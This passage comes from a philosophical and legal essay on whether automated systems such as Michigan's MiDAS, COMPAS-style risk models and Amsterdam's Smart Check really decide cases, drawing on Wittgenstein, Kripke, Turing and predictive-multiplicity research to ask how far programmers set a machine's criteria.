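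D'Amato argued that having computers decide cases would be cheaper and more predictable than litigation. Each side could type in the facts it hoped to prove and learn the result in advance, so many lawsuits would never start. A mass of precedents may confuse a judge, or the judge may want one side to win, while the computer would apply every precedent consistently. He admitted that the law might stop developing in areas that computers took over, but thought legislatures and the highest court could still change it.

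He wanted to begin with procedural questions rather than guilt, such as which court should hear a case or which state's law applies to an accident. He considered criminal trials the worst place to start, partly because an American jury can acquit a defendant against the law, and a computer bound to follow the law could not offer that safeguard. In his scheme, people would still establish the facts. A jury might find that a man was driving at 63, and the computer would give the parties the legal consequences.

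D'Amato's system is also a poor example of premise 2. His researchers would choose which facts to record, but the regression would produce the weights, so by the definitions used here the system would be a learned classifier.

J. C. Smith, a law professor who ran a research project on artificial intelligence at the University of British Columbia, criticized the question itself. In *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (1998), he argued that it makes sense only if legal language is fairly clear and stable and legal reasoning follows rules. He traced the belief in such a system to two old mistakes, which he called "Leibnitz's fallacy", the idea that people could express all thought in a precise universal language and then settle their disputes by calculating, and "Descartes' error", the idea that a mind can exist without a body. Citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients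 with brain damage, Smith argued that people who can no longer feel emotion may still be able to pick the best plan but cannot act on it, and that intelligence requires the ability to act.

D'Amato openly assumed that the law is determinate and called the exercise theoretical, so the assumption is no objection to him. Smith's point matters more to anyone who wants to build the system, because real law has the open texture that D'Amato assumed away. The argument about emotion is weaker here. A program can compute interest on a tax debt without wanting anything, so Smith would have to show that applying the law to a particular case takes the kind of intelligence that depends on a body. He also supported his scepticism by observing that no computer could handle language as well as a two-year-old, which was fair in 1998 but is no longer true.

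The speeding experiment gives some support to each man. Even a numerical law left so much open, which counts against D'Amato. But once an authority announces that an unbroken run of readings is one offence and that the margin is 5 km/h, the law is determinate on those points, and drivers can find out what it is. Open texture depends partly on how much lawmakers choose to settle beforehand. If they settle everything, they can no longer examine a case like the toy car before deciding it.

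### Following a rule and conforming to it

So far, the criteria have come from the people who wrote the code. There is also a philosophical reason to think that a machine depends on people for its standards, even when its program contains no mistakes.

Behaviour conforms to a rule when it matches what the rule requires. A planet's motion conforms to Kepler's laws, but the planet does not follow them, since it has no grasp of what it ought to do and cannot make a mistake. Someone who follows a rule treats it as a standard. She acts as she does because the rule requires it, and if she finds she has broken it, she has a reason to correct herself.

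Ludwig Wittgenstein examined this difference in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues it correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the teacher's rule and a different one, "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". Past behaviour alone therefore cannot show which rule someone is following. Wittgenstein added that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it, because otherwise nobody could ever get a rule wrong. He looked for the difference in the shared practices of teaching, using and correcting a rule.

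Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that examining a machine alone cannot settle whether it is malfunctioning, because that depends on what its designers intended. A machine's mechanism does not guarantee the intended output, since its parts can wear out or melt and it can handle only a limited range of numbers. If an adding machine prints 5 as the sum of 68 and 57, it has done what a physical object in that condition does. People call this a malfunction because the designer meant the machine to add. If the designer had wanted a device that prints 5 for exactly those inputs, the machine would be working perfectly.

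The program that issues 500 tickets, for example, works as intended if its author meant to punish every reading above the limit. If he meant to punish each stretch of speeding once, the same code with the same output contains a bug.

Kripke's example is simple because it has one designer with one intention, whereas public software is shaped by several parties with different intentions. A legislature intends to punish fraud, an agency intends to recover money quickly, and a contractor intends to meet the specification. The same output can be correct by the contractor's standard and wrong by the legislature's, so asking whether the program did what "the designers" intended is not enough.

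This supports the argument from programming somewhat, because it suggests that a speed camera only conforms to the limit of 50 rather than following it, while people supply the standard that makes its output right or wrong. However, Kripke raised the same puzzle about people. He argued that no fact about a single person, taken alone, settles which rule she means to follow, and that saying she got it right makes sense only within a community that checks and corrects her. If depending on others for a standard ruled out rule-following, people could not follow rules either.

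### MiDAS and the claimant who did not answer

In Michigan, conditions in a computer program severely affected thousands of people. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Until August 2015 the agency let it produce findings of fraud that no employee had examined.

A finding of fraud in this setting is partly a finding about a person's intent. Someone who misunderstands a form may have to return an overpayment, but she commits fraud only if she intentionally misled the agency.

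A federal appeals court described the system's five-step process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The description is largely the claimants' own, because the case was at an early stage, when judges must take claimants' factual allegations as true.

1. MiDAS compared claims with other records, such as the earnings that employers had reported, and flagged any that did not match.
2. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to the claimant's online account with the agency. The questionnaire asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed that she was entitled to benefits. She had ten days to reply.
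3. A logic tree, which is a branching series of conditions, processed the reply. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did the absence of an answer.
4. MiDAS issued a notice that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information.
5. The agency demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times their amount. If the claimant did not appeal in time, it could take the money from her tax refunds and wages.

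In outline, the criterion was

fraud = flag AND (no answer within ten days OR an incriminating answer).

None of these conditions mentions intent, although intent is what separates fraud from a mistake. The programmers had put silence in its place.

An invented example shows how this could go wrong for an honest claimant. Dana earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. For the remaining seven weeks she draws $300 a week in benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer reports only her total for the quarter. According to the claimants, MiDAS spread such totals evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, so it would credit Dana with $600 a week, including the seven weeks in which she earned nothing. If weekly earnings of $600 rule out any benefit, all seven of her reports would look false, and MiDAS would flag her claim.

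By this time Dana has a new job and no longer checks her online account, so the questionnaire sent there goes unanswered for ten days. MiDAS follows the "no answer" branch of its logic tree and returns a finding of fraud. Dana owes the $2,100 she received plus a penalty of $8,400, a total of $10,500 before interest. If the notice also goes to the account or to an old address, she may miss the deadline for an appeal and learn of the finding only when her tax refund doesn't arrive.

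The conditions worked as specified at each step. The flag was on, no answer came within ten days, and the formula returns "fraud" for that combination. But the finding was false under the law, which punishes intentional deceit. Dana was not guilty in the factual sense either, because she had received no money that she was not entitled to.

### How many findings were wrong

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had produced automatically and decided that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong. It also reviewed 14,454 findings in which staff played some part, and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

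The 93% is the share of these fraud findings that the agency reversed. It is not the share of all claimants whom MiDAS wrongly accused, because most claimants never received a fraud finding. It also does not measure how much real fraud the system missed. A reversal does not prove that the claimant was entitled to every dollar, since the agency may have overpaid her because of an honest mistake.

The agency was also reviewing its own work while people were suing over it, so it may have cleared people too readily to end the dispute. Even if half of the people it cleared had committed fraud, about 47% of the automated findings would still have been wrong.

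The comparison between 93% and 47.5% is much less reliable. It suggests that involving staff halved the error rate, but staff may have worked on different kinds of cases, and the findings the agency reviewed may not have been typical of those staff handled. "Some part" could also mean anything from a thorough investigation to a few clicks. Hartzog and colleagues had proposed that an agency that automates the analysis of a case should keep a person at a later stage to review the result. Michigan's figures are a warning about how to do this, because nearly half of the reviewed findings that involved staff were still wrong. A reviewer who sees only "no answer" on a screen has little more information than the logic tree had.

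### The lawsuits

Claimants challenged the system in federal court in *Zynda v. Arwood* (2016), where a district judge let them pursue their claim that the agency had denied people due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes their property. The state settled in 2017 and agreed to stop making fraud findings by computer alone.

In *Cahoo*, agency officials asked for immunity from the claim that they had violated due process. The appeals court refused in 2019. It held that, if the allegations were true, the officials had deprived people of property without adequate notice or a proper opportunity to respond, and that any reasonable official would have known this was unlawful. The court let the claim continue but did not decide who was liable.

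Claimants obtained compensation through the state courts. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their rights under the state constitution. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

### What the programmers chose

The people who designed MiDAS chose to spread earnings evenly over a quarter, to allow ten days for a reply, and to treat silence as proof of intent. (Some of them were officials who never wrote code, so "programmers" in premise 2 has to include them.) Somebody stated each of these conditions and could have stated a different one. For example, a designer could have sent every unanswered questionnaire to a member of staff, who might then have noticed that Dana's earnings stopped when her job did.

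Nobody chose the result for Dana. The designers had never heard of her, her employer supplied a correct total, and she stopped checking an account she no longer needed. The finding followed from the conditions and these facts, but nobody looked at both and concluded that she had lied.

A defender of the argument may reply that anyone who chooses a rule chooses all its results. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 50 has decided that everyone who drives at 63 is over it, including drivers it will never meet. That is true of the speed limit because the legislature wanted to pick out exactly those people who drive over 50. The designers of MiDAS wanted to pick out fraudsters and can hardly have wanted to pick out people who had stopped reading their messages, but they chose a condition that turned out to be a very bad sign of fraud. They may well deserve blame for choosing a rule carelessly,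 but not for a judgement about Dana, because they never made one.

If deciding means concluding, the programmers did not decide that Dana was guilty, even though they wrote every condition that led to the finding. People who use the argument from programming often assume that if the machine did not make a decision, the programmers must have. But Dana was penalized $8,400 without any person having concluded that she was guilty.

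## Criteria learned from data

People wrote every condition in MiDAS, including the one that treated silence as proof of intent. In a learned classifier, the condition that separates "fraud" from "no fraud" may be one that nobody stated. Premise 2, that programmers set a machine's criteria, therefore looks weakest here. But developers still make many choices before and after fitting the model, and some matter more than the weights.

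### How training fixes a criterion

Suppose a benefits agency has files on 1,000 closed cases and wants to train a classifier to detect fraud. One simple method has six steps.

1. The developers choose which past cases to use and which facts to record about each. These facts are the classifier's features. Here there are two: *a* is 1 if the claimant moved house during the claim, *b* is 1 if her figures differ from her employer's, and each is otherwise 0.
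2. They choose the label, which means choosing what in the files will count as "fraud".
3. They choose a type of model. Logistic regression, a common one, gives each case a score *s* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* and turns it into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).
4. They choose an error measure, a formula for how bad each mistake is. Logistic regression normally adds −ln *p* for every case labelled "fraud" and −ln(1 − *p*) for every other case. Giving an innocent claimant a probability of 0.73 therefore adds 1.31 to the total error, while giving her 0.05 adds only 0.05.
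5. A fitting procedure starts with arbitrary weights, works out the total error over the 1,000 cases, changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling.
6. The developers or the agency choose a threshold.

Suppose the fitting produces *s* = −4 + 2*a* + 3*b*. A claimant with both features scores −4 + 2 + 3 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The classifier flags her at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

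Nobody at the agency decided that a difference in earnings should count for 3 and a house move for 2. These weights follow from the 1,000 cases and the earlier choices, and would have been different with other cases. The developers did state the threshold, so they set it in the narrow sense of "set". They set the weights only in the wide sense, in which arranging whatever produces a criterion counts as setting it.

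### Equally accurate models that disagree

Another team might fit a model to slightly different past cases and get *s* = −4 + *a* + 2.5*b*. The same claimant scores −0.5 on this model, which gives a probability of 0.38, so she is cleared at a threshold of 0.5.

| House move (*a*) | Earnings differ (*b*) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
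| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the models give different results only for people with both features. The first flags all of them and the second flags none. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 claimants have both features and that 20 of those 40 committed fraud. The first model then wrongly flags 20 innocent people, and the second misses 20 guilty ones. Since they make the same mistakes about everyone else, the models are equally accurate overall.

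The agency cannot choose between the two models by counting mistakes. It could use the error measure from step 4, by which the second model does better on these 40 people, because 0.38 is closer than 0.73 to the true share of one half. But an agency that cared most about catching fraud would prefer the first model, and that priority cannot be learned from the files.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as models that perform almost equally well giving the same person conflicting labels. It gives an extreme example with 100 people and two yes/no features, with 25 people for each combination of features. Applied to fraud, people with exactly one of the features are guilty, and people with neither or both are innocent. No model that only adds up weighted features can classify all four groups correctly. Four different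 models each classify three groups correctly, so all four are 75% accurate, but every person gets "guilty" from at least one model and "innocent" from at least one other.

Probabilities can conflict in the same way. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports, from experiments in 2022, that near-optimal models can give the same person substantially different risk estimates.

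### How often it happens

Much of the evidence comes from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers trained their own models on a public dataset of people COMPAS had scored, so their results are about how hard the prediction is, not the commercial product.

Marx and colleagues first found the most accurate linear classifier for 5,380 people in that dataset. It was wrong about roughly a third of them. Then, for each person, they looked for the most accurate linear classifier that would give that person the opposite label. For 44% of people, they found one with an error rate within one percentage point of the best. A single classifier within that margin changed the labels of 17% of people. Across eight American datasets, the share of people with conflicting labels ranged from 4% to 53%.

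The effect is large partly because the predictions are poor. When two models give a person different labels, one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is two thirds if each model is wrong about a third of people, but only 2% if each is wrong about 1%.

Slightly different data can also change a person's label, even if nobody goes looking for rival models. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regressions on random resamples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly over another. The researchers also trained 101 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, each grown from a random selection of the data. They measured how often two models with *B*₀ and *B*₁ votes for the two labels, out of *B* in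 total, would agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁/(*B*(*B* − 1)).

The value is 1 if all 101 forests agree and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. About half of the people had a value below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 forests disagreed with the rest. For nearly a quarter of people, the value was close to 0.5, so their label was little better than a coin toss.

A more recent study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found much less disagreement. It examined RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built 78 models that were about equally accurate and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same person the same label 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The models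 weighted the features very differently, but they mostly disagreed about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

The 44% is the share of people for whom a thorough search can find a near-best model that changes their label, while the 91% is how often two models from a given collection agree. When Marx and colleagues tried a cruder search, using 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions, only 10% of people had conflicting labels. Singh and Castillo also accepted only models that had similar error rates across groups and in which progress in rehabilitation could not raise a prisoner's predicted risk. They suggest that these requirements may have narrowed the range. Even so, about 560 of the 1,881 people would have received a different prediction from at least one of the models.

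### When a random seed settles the label

Many training programs use random numbers, for example to select cases or to set the starting weights of a neural network. The computer generates these numbers from a seed, which is a number the developer supplies. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, a study of medical diagnosis, warns that relying on a single model lets a random seed ultimately determine some patients' diagnoses.

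Suppose a developer sets the random seed to 42 and the resulting classifier flags a claimant named Ruth. With a seed of 43, it would have cleared her. The developer had never heard of Ruth and had no reason to prefer 42 to 43, so she chose Ruth's label only in the way that someone who tosses a coin chooses heads. The classifier didn't choose it either, because the seed was fixed before the classifier existed, so nobody chose the result, as with Dana in Michigan.

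*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) describes disagreement that comes from which data happened to reach the developers. Somebody at least chooses a seed, but the developers may have no control over the data. If a few more honest claimants had moved house in the year the files cover, the weight on *a* might have been lower and Ruth might have gone free.

The lawyers' phrase "code is law" fits MiDAS, because the people who wrote it fixed a result for every combination of facts. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports an argument by Cooper, Frankle and De Sa that the phrase doesn't fit machine learning, because one training program can produce a distribution of outcomes. The program's author fixes the distribution but not which outcome a particular person will get.

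However, developers can find out how much depends on chance. If they train 100 models, see that half give Ruth one label and half the other, and still deploy one of them, they have knowingly chosen to let chance decide her label. Cooper and colleagues propose combining the models instead and returning no label when they disagree too much. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the near-equal models, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, this wrongly classed 28% of non-reoffenders as reoffenders, down from 43% for the single models they started from, but it missed 31% of reoffenders, up from 17%. People would have stated the lowest-score rule explicitly, so adopting it would make premise 2 true again of the cases that chance used to settle.

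*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) asked 357 crowdworkers how to handle such conflicts. They preferred a human decision-maker, and disliked both relying on one arbitrary model and picking between models at random. It is less clear how often an arbitrary label leads to an arbitrary decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that earlier research generally did not test whether differences between models still affect the outcome when people make the final decisions.

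### What the label records

Fitting finds weights that predict the label, and the label is only as accurate as the records it comes from. If the agency trains a model on a box in its files marked "previously found to have cheated", the model predicts what investigators will find, which may differ from what claimants have done.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 50 of whom cheat. Investigators check 400 randomly chosen people in the first district and 100 in the second, and catch every cheat they check. The files will show about 20 cheats in the first district and 5 in the second. If developers train a model on these files and count everyone else as honest, the model will treat living in the first district as a sign of fraud, although cheating is equally common in both. If the agency then sends more investigators there because of the model, the next files will seem to confirm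 the pattern.

Insurers have this problem too. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains that they observe fraud only in the claims they investigate. An insurer that investigates only claims resembling past fraud will therefore learn little about new kinds. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that policing and arrests in America tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against black citizens. Most of the COMPAS studies predict rearrest, but an arrest establishes neither factual nor legal guilt, since police can arrest someone who did nothing and whom no court will convict.

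RisCanvi uses a stricter label, which records whether a person received a new prison sentence and entered prison to serve it within five years of release. This label still needs care, because courts can be so slow that someone returns to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence. Singh and Castillo therefore turned the legal definition into a program that labels each release, and researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice corrected samples of its output until its labels matched their own. This rule-encoded classifier produced the labels for the learned classifiers, so a mistake in its rules would have passed into all of them. A model trained on MiDAS's findings would likewise have learned to treat a failure to respond as fraud.

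Language models can now make some of the developers' choices. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems handle company data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to review 308 couriers and deactivate those who stole orders. Its examples of thieves were earlier couriers whom an automated risk engine had deactivated or against whom staff had confirmed a theft. It built four kinds of model and added features about routes. On later data, the resulting system ranked a labelled thief above a labelled non-thief about 93% of the time. That figure measures agreement with the labels, which Astra described in its note as proxies rather than independent proof of intent. The instructions had recommended those labels, but no programmer chose the features or fitted the models. Premise 2 holds here only if the people who wrote the instructions count as having set criteria that they neither stated nor trained.

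### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair classifier for welfare applications shows that developers can control a great deal and still not get the criterion they want. Caseworkers there send suspicious applications to investigators, who can ask for bank records and visit people's homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing the classifier, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations.

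The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal code. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can read. Its label was "investigation-worthy", so a flag was not a finding of fraud. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

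Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested the model with the city's help. At a threshold of 0.56, the original version flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which suggests a bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, mistakes were more common for the Dutch (39.6%) than for the non-Dutch (33.3%), which suggests the opposite bias. When groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, reducing the gap on one such measure can widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated.

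To do this, the developers changed how much each past case counted. Among applicants who had needed investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and among the others they did the reverse. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western ones. After the change, the difference nearly disappeared.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse, and from April to July according to the register.) Smart Check flagged more people than before, and the Pulitzer Center reports that it was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed a closer look. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly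 flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that Amsterdam shelved the project in the autumn of 2024.

These results have some weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests themselves, and they could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier figures. Amsterdam went back to its old process when it stopped the pilot, but that process was not fair either. By the city's own analysis, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

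A defender of premise 2 could point out that the developers could read their model before they used it. A legislature that passes a bill somebody else drafted still makes the law, and a city that reads and approves a fitted criterion might likewise be said to set it. This is a good reply for models that people can read, but not for a neural network with millions of weights that nobody can follow. But the city approved its criterion without knowing whom it would pick out among new applicants. An authority that sets a speed camera to 50 gets the limit it chose, whereas the city tried to remove one bias and got another.

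### How many flagged people are guilty

More than half of Smart Check's training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real welfare recipients. Lighthouse concludes that the threshold was too low for the pilot. The underlying problem affects any search for something rare.

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them, or 100, are guilty of fraud. A classifier flags 90% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. It therefore flags 90 guilty people and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only about 15% of the people it flags (90 of 585) are guilty.

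The classifier is still correct for about 95% of the 10,000 claimants. One that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when guilt is rare. If half of the claimants were guilty, as in a training set like Amsterdam's, then at the same rates 4,500 of the 4,750 people flagged would be guilty, or about 95%. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that share, 270 of the 755 people flagged would be guilty, or about 36%.

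A higher threshold would help with this. Suppose it lowered the two rates to 60% and 0.5%. The classifier would then flag 60 guilty people and about 50 innocent ones, so just over half of those flagged would be guilty. But 40 guilty people would escape instead of 10. (Whether even a very high probability could justify a conviction is a separate question.)

### Whether training can be free of values

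The choice between those two thresholds depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that flagging an innocent person does harm *I* and missing a guilty one does harm *G*. If someone has a probability *p* of being guilty, flagging her has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*I*, and clearing her has an expected harm of *pG*. Flagging does less harm when

*p* > *I*/(*I* + *G*).

Cooper and colleagues use the same formula for setting thresholds. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, while 0.9 implies that flagging an innocent person is nine times worse than missing a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer, a ratio that gives a threshold of about 0.91. If Smart Check's scores had been reliable probabilities, its threshold of 0.56 would imply that a needless investigation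 is only about 1.3 times as bad as a missed one. Data about claimants cannot show which ratio is right.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values enter much earlier than the choice of threshold. Any finite body of evidence fits more than one conclusion, so nobody can judge a new case by considering "just the facts", the approach of the detective in the television series *Dragnet*. To get from past cases to a new one, a scientist or a learning program must also rely on assumptions that the evidence does not supply. In machine learning, these include the parameters and constraints that developers choose.

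Some philosophers of science accept this but hold that only values connected with truth, such as accuracy and simplicity, should guide the choice of assumptions. Johnson uses two arguments from feminist philosophy of science against applying this ideal to learning programs. The first, the argument from inductive risk, is that evidence never makes a conclusion certain, so anyone who accepts a conclusion must consider how bad it would be to be wrong. The second, the argument against demarcation, is that people cannot cleanly separate truth-related values from moral and political ones. Her main example is predicting reoffending, where she thinks disputes about fairness repeat these older arguments.

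Johnson also considers whether a program could avoid this problem by only calculating probabilities from fixed evidence and leaving everything else to people. The agency's classifier would then report 0.73 and no label. She answers that values might still shape the calculation, because of the demarcation problem, and that such a program would have very limited uses. The first part of her answer is easier to doubt, because once people have fixed the cases, features, label, type of model and error measure, finding the weights is arithmetic, much like calculating interest on a tax debt. But the 0.73 still depends on those human choices.

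If Johnson is right, a learned classifier cannot be a neutral reading of the facts, which gives some support to premise 2 in the wide sense, because the values come from people. But it does not follow that people set the criterion in the narrow sense. Amsterdam's officials chose a measure of fairness, defended it and changed the training data to satisfy it, and the pilot still distributed wrongful flags in a way none of them had chosen.

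## Whether criteria that come from outside rule out choice

Premise 3 of the argument from programming is that a system does not itself choose if others set its criteria. Officials and programmers stated the conditions in MiDAS, and Amsterdam's developers arranged everything that produced the weights in Smart Check. A defender can therefore accept every complication about the word "set" and still say that both systems got their criteria from outside. But the defender also needs to explain why an outside origin should prevent choice. "Choose" must have its thick sense here, because even a speed camera chooses in the thin sense.

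### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing discussed this as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

His quicker reply was that machines surprised him all the time. He admitted this was largely his own fault, because he calculated in a hurry what a machine would do and got it wrong. He also thought that people who deny machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

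Surprise is a weak reply because it depends on what the observer knows. In his own paper, Turing describes a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defies anyone to predict from its answers what it would do with a new number. Its answers would surprise almost anyone, but Turing had written every step, and nobody would say that the program chose them in the thick sense.

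Predictability doesn't rule out choice either. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) mentions that his friends know what he likes, so they can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but he still chooses the drink.

Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, objects that Turing replaced the question of whether a machine can originate something with the question of whether it can surprise someone. Her example, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), is a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. No expert had seen the value of that move, and it made them reconsider their understanding of the game, but the rules of Go already allowed it. In her view, originating something requires the ability to question and change the rules one has been given, while remaining intelligible to the people who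 share them.

Turing's better reply was that machines could learn, and Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that this is key to understanding his answer to Lovelace. Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind, then teaching it through rewards, punishments and instructions in some language. The teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine. To the objection that a machine's rules cannot change because they must already describe how it will react to being taught, Turing answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He compared the fixed ones to the Constitution of the United States.

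In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that a machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he added that we need not know what we are ordering, just as someone who plants a seed gets a plant whether or not he understands germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

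Learning challenges premise 3 in a way that surprise doesn't. Turing had stated the rule behind his sixteen-digit program, even though other people didn't know it. When a machine learns a rule, there may be nobody who stated it, so a defender of the premise can no longer say that the machine only carries out somebody's instruction. But this doesn't show that the machine chooses, because once training ends, a classifier applies its weights as mechanically as the camera applies its limit.

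### A present-day version

In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), Rainer Rehak restates the objection for current systems. He argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative way of acting, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He says that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, and that ChatGPT's answers vary only because its developers deliberately built in random parameters. When a system does not serve its purpose, its makers adjust it, which he takes as a further sign that it is a tool. He also worries that talk of independent agents distracts people from the companies and authorities that build these systems or buy them for their own purposes.

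Most of this does not depend on premise 3. AI systems that lack consciousness or internal representations would still lack them if they had written their own goals. Rehak is right that random numbers add no agency, as the case of Ruth and the random seed showed. Being corrected by others is weak evidence that something is a tool, because appeal courts correct judges. The remaining claim is that the intentions come from outside.

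### Where judges and jurors get their criteria

The parity reply is that premise 3, as it stands, applies to people as well as machines. A judge takes the definition of theft from a statute, and jurors take it from the judge's instructions. If criteria that come from outside rule out choice, then neither the judge nor the jurors choose, and by premise 4 they do not decide guilt. The argument from programming would then prove that nobody has ever decided a criminal case under a law that somebody else made.

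The trial of Linda Hudson and Elaine Taylor suggests that choice depends on how much is left to decide, rather than on where the criteria come from. The jurors would have received the law on duress from somebody else whether or not the judge had let them consider that defence. His direction not to consider it mattered because it left them less to decide.

A judge's or juror's own sense of what is reasonable also comes partly from outside her. Genes shape her temperament, and parents, teachers and colleagues shape her standards. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work was not just the growth of a seed planted in them by teaching. Courts do not treat such influences as an obstacle to responsibility. As List points out, a judge who asks whether a defendant acted freely does not require him to have controlled how his character formed, because nobody could meet that requirement.

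Hew's test, which traces a system's rules back to their source, has the same difficulty. An adult passes it, but a learning machine fails because its capacity for learning came from its programmers. Yet the adult didn't create her own capacity for learning either. Hew could answer that hers came from evolution, but then he is objecting to having a designer, not to having criteria from outside.

The parity reply does combine two ways of getting a standard from outside. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch a man he will squeak". A statute is a rule of conduct for a judge, who can read, misunderstand or ignore it. Her genes affect her only as causes, and the condition in MiDAS that treated silence as fraud worked the same way. A defender can fairly say that the statute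 is a bad comparison for the code, but in doing so concedes that the problem is how a system takes up its criteria, not where they come from.

The parity reply shows that premise 3 is too broad, but not that any machine chooses. A defender can narrow the premise by naming something that judges have and machines lack. A judge can reinterpret or refuse a criterion, she can endorse it as her own, and nobody designed her to produce a given result.

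### Reinterpreting or refusing a criterion

A judge applying Hart's ban on vehicles to a toy car can ask what the ban was for. An American jury can acquit a defendant even when the law calls for a conviction. In both cases, people can depart from the obvious reading of a rule they did not write.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a detailed account of this capacity in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process that leads to an action, which they call the mechanism, responds to reasons. The mechanism must be *receptive*, meaning that through it the person recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. It must also be *reactive*, meaning that in at least some possible situation with a sufficient reason to act differently, it would lead the person to act differently for that reason. They require more receptivity than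 reactivity because people often see a good reason and fail to act on it, and we still hold them responsible.

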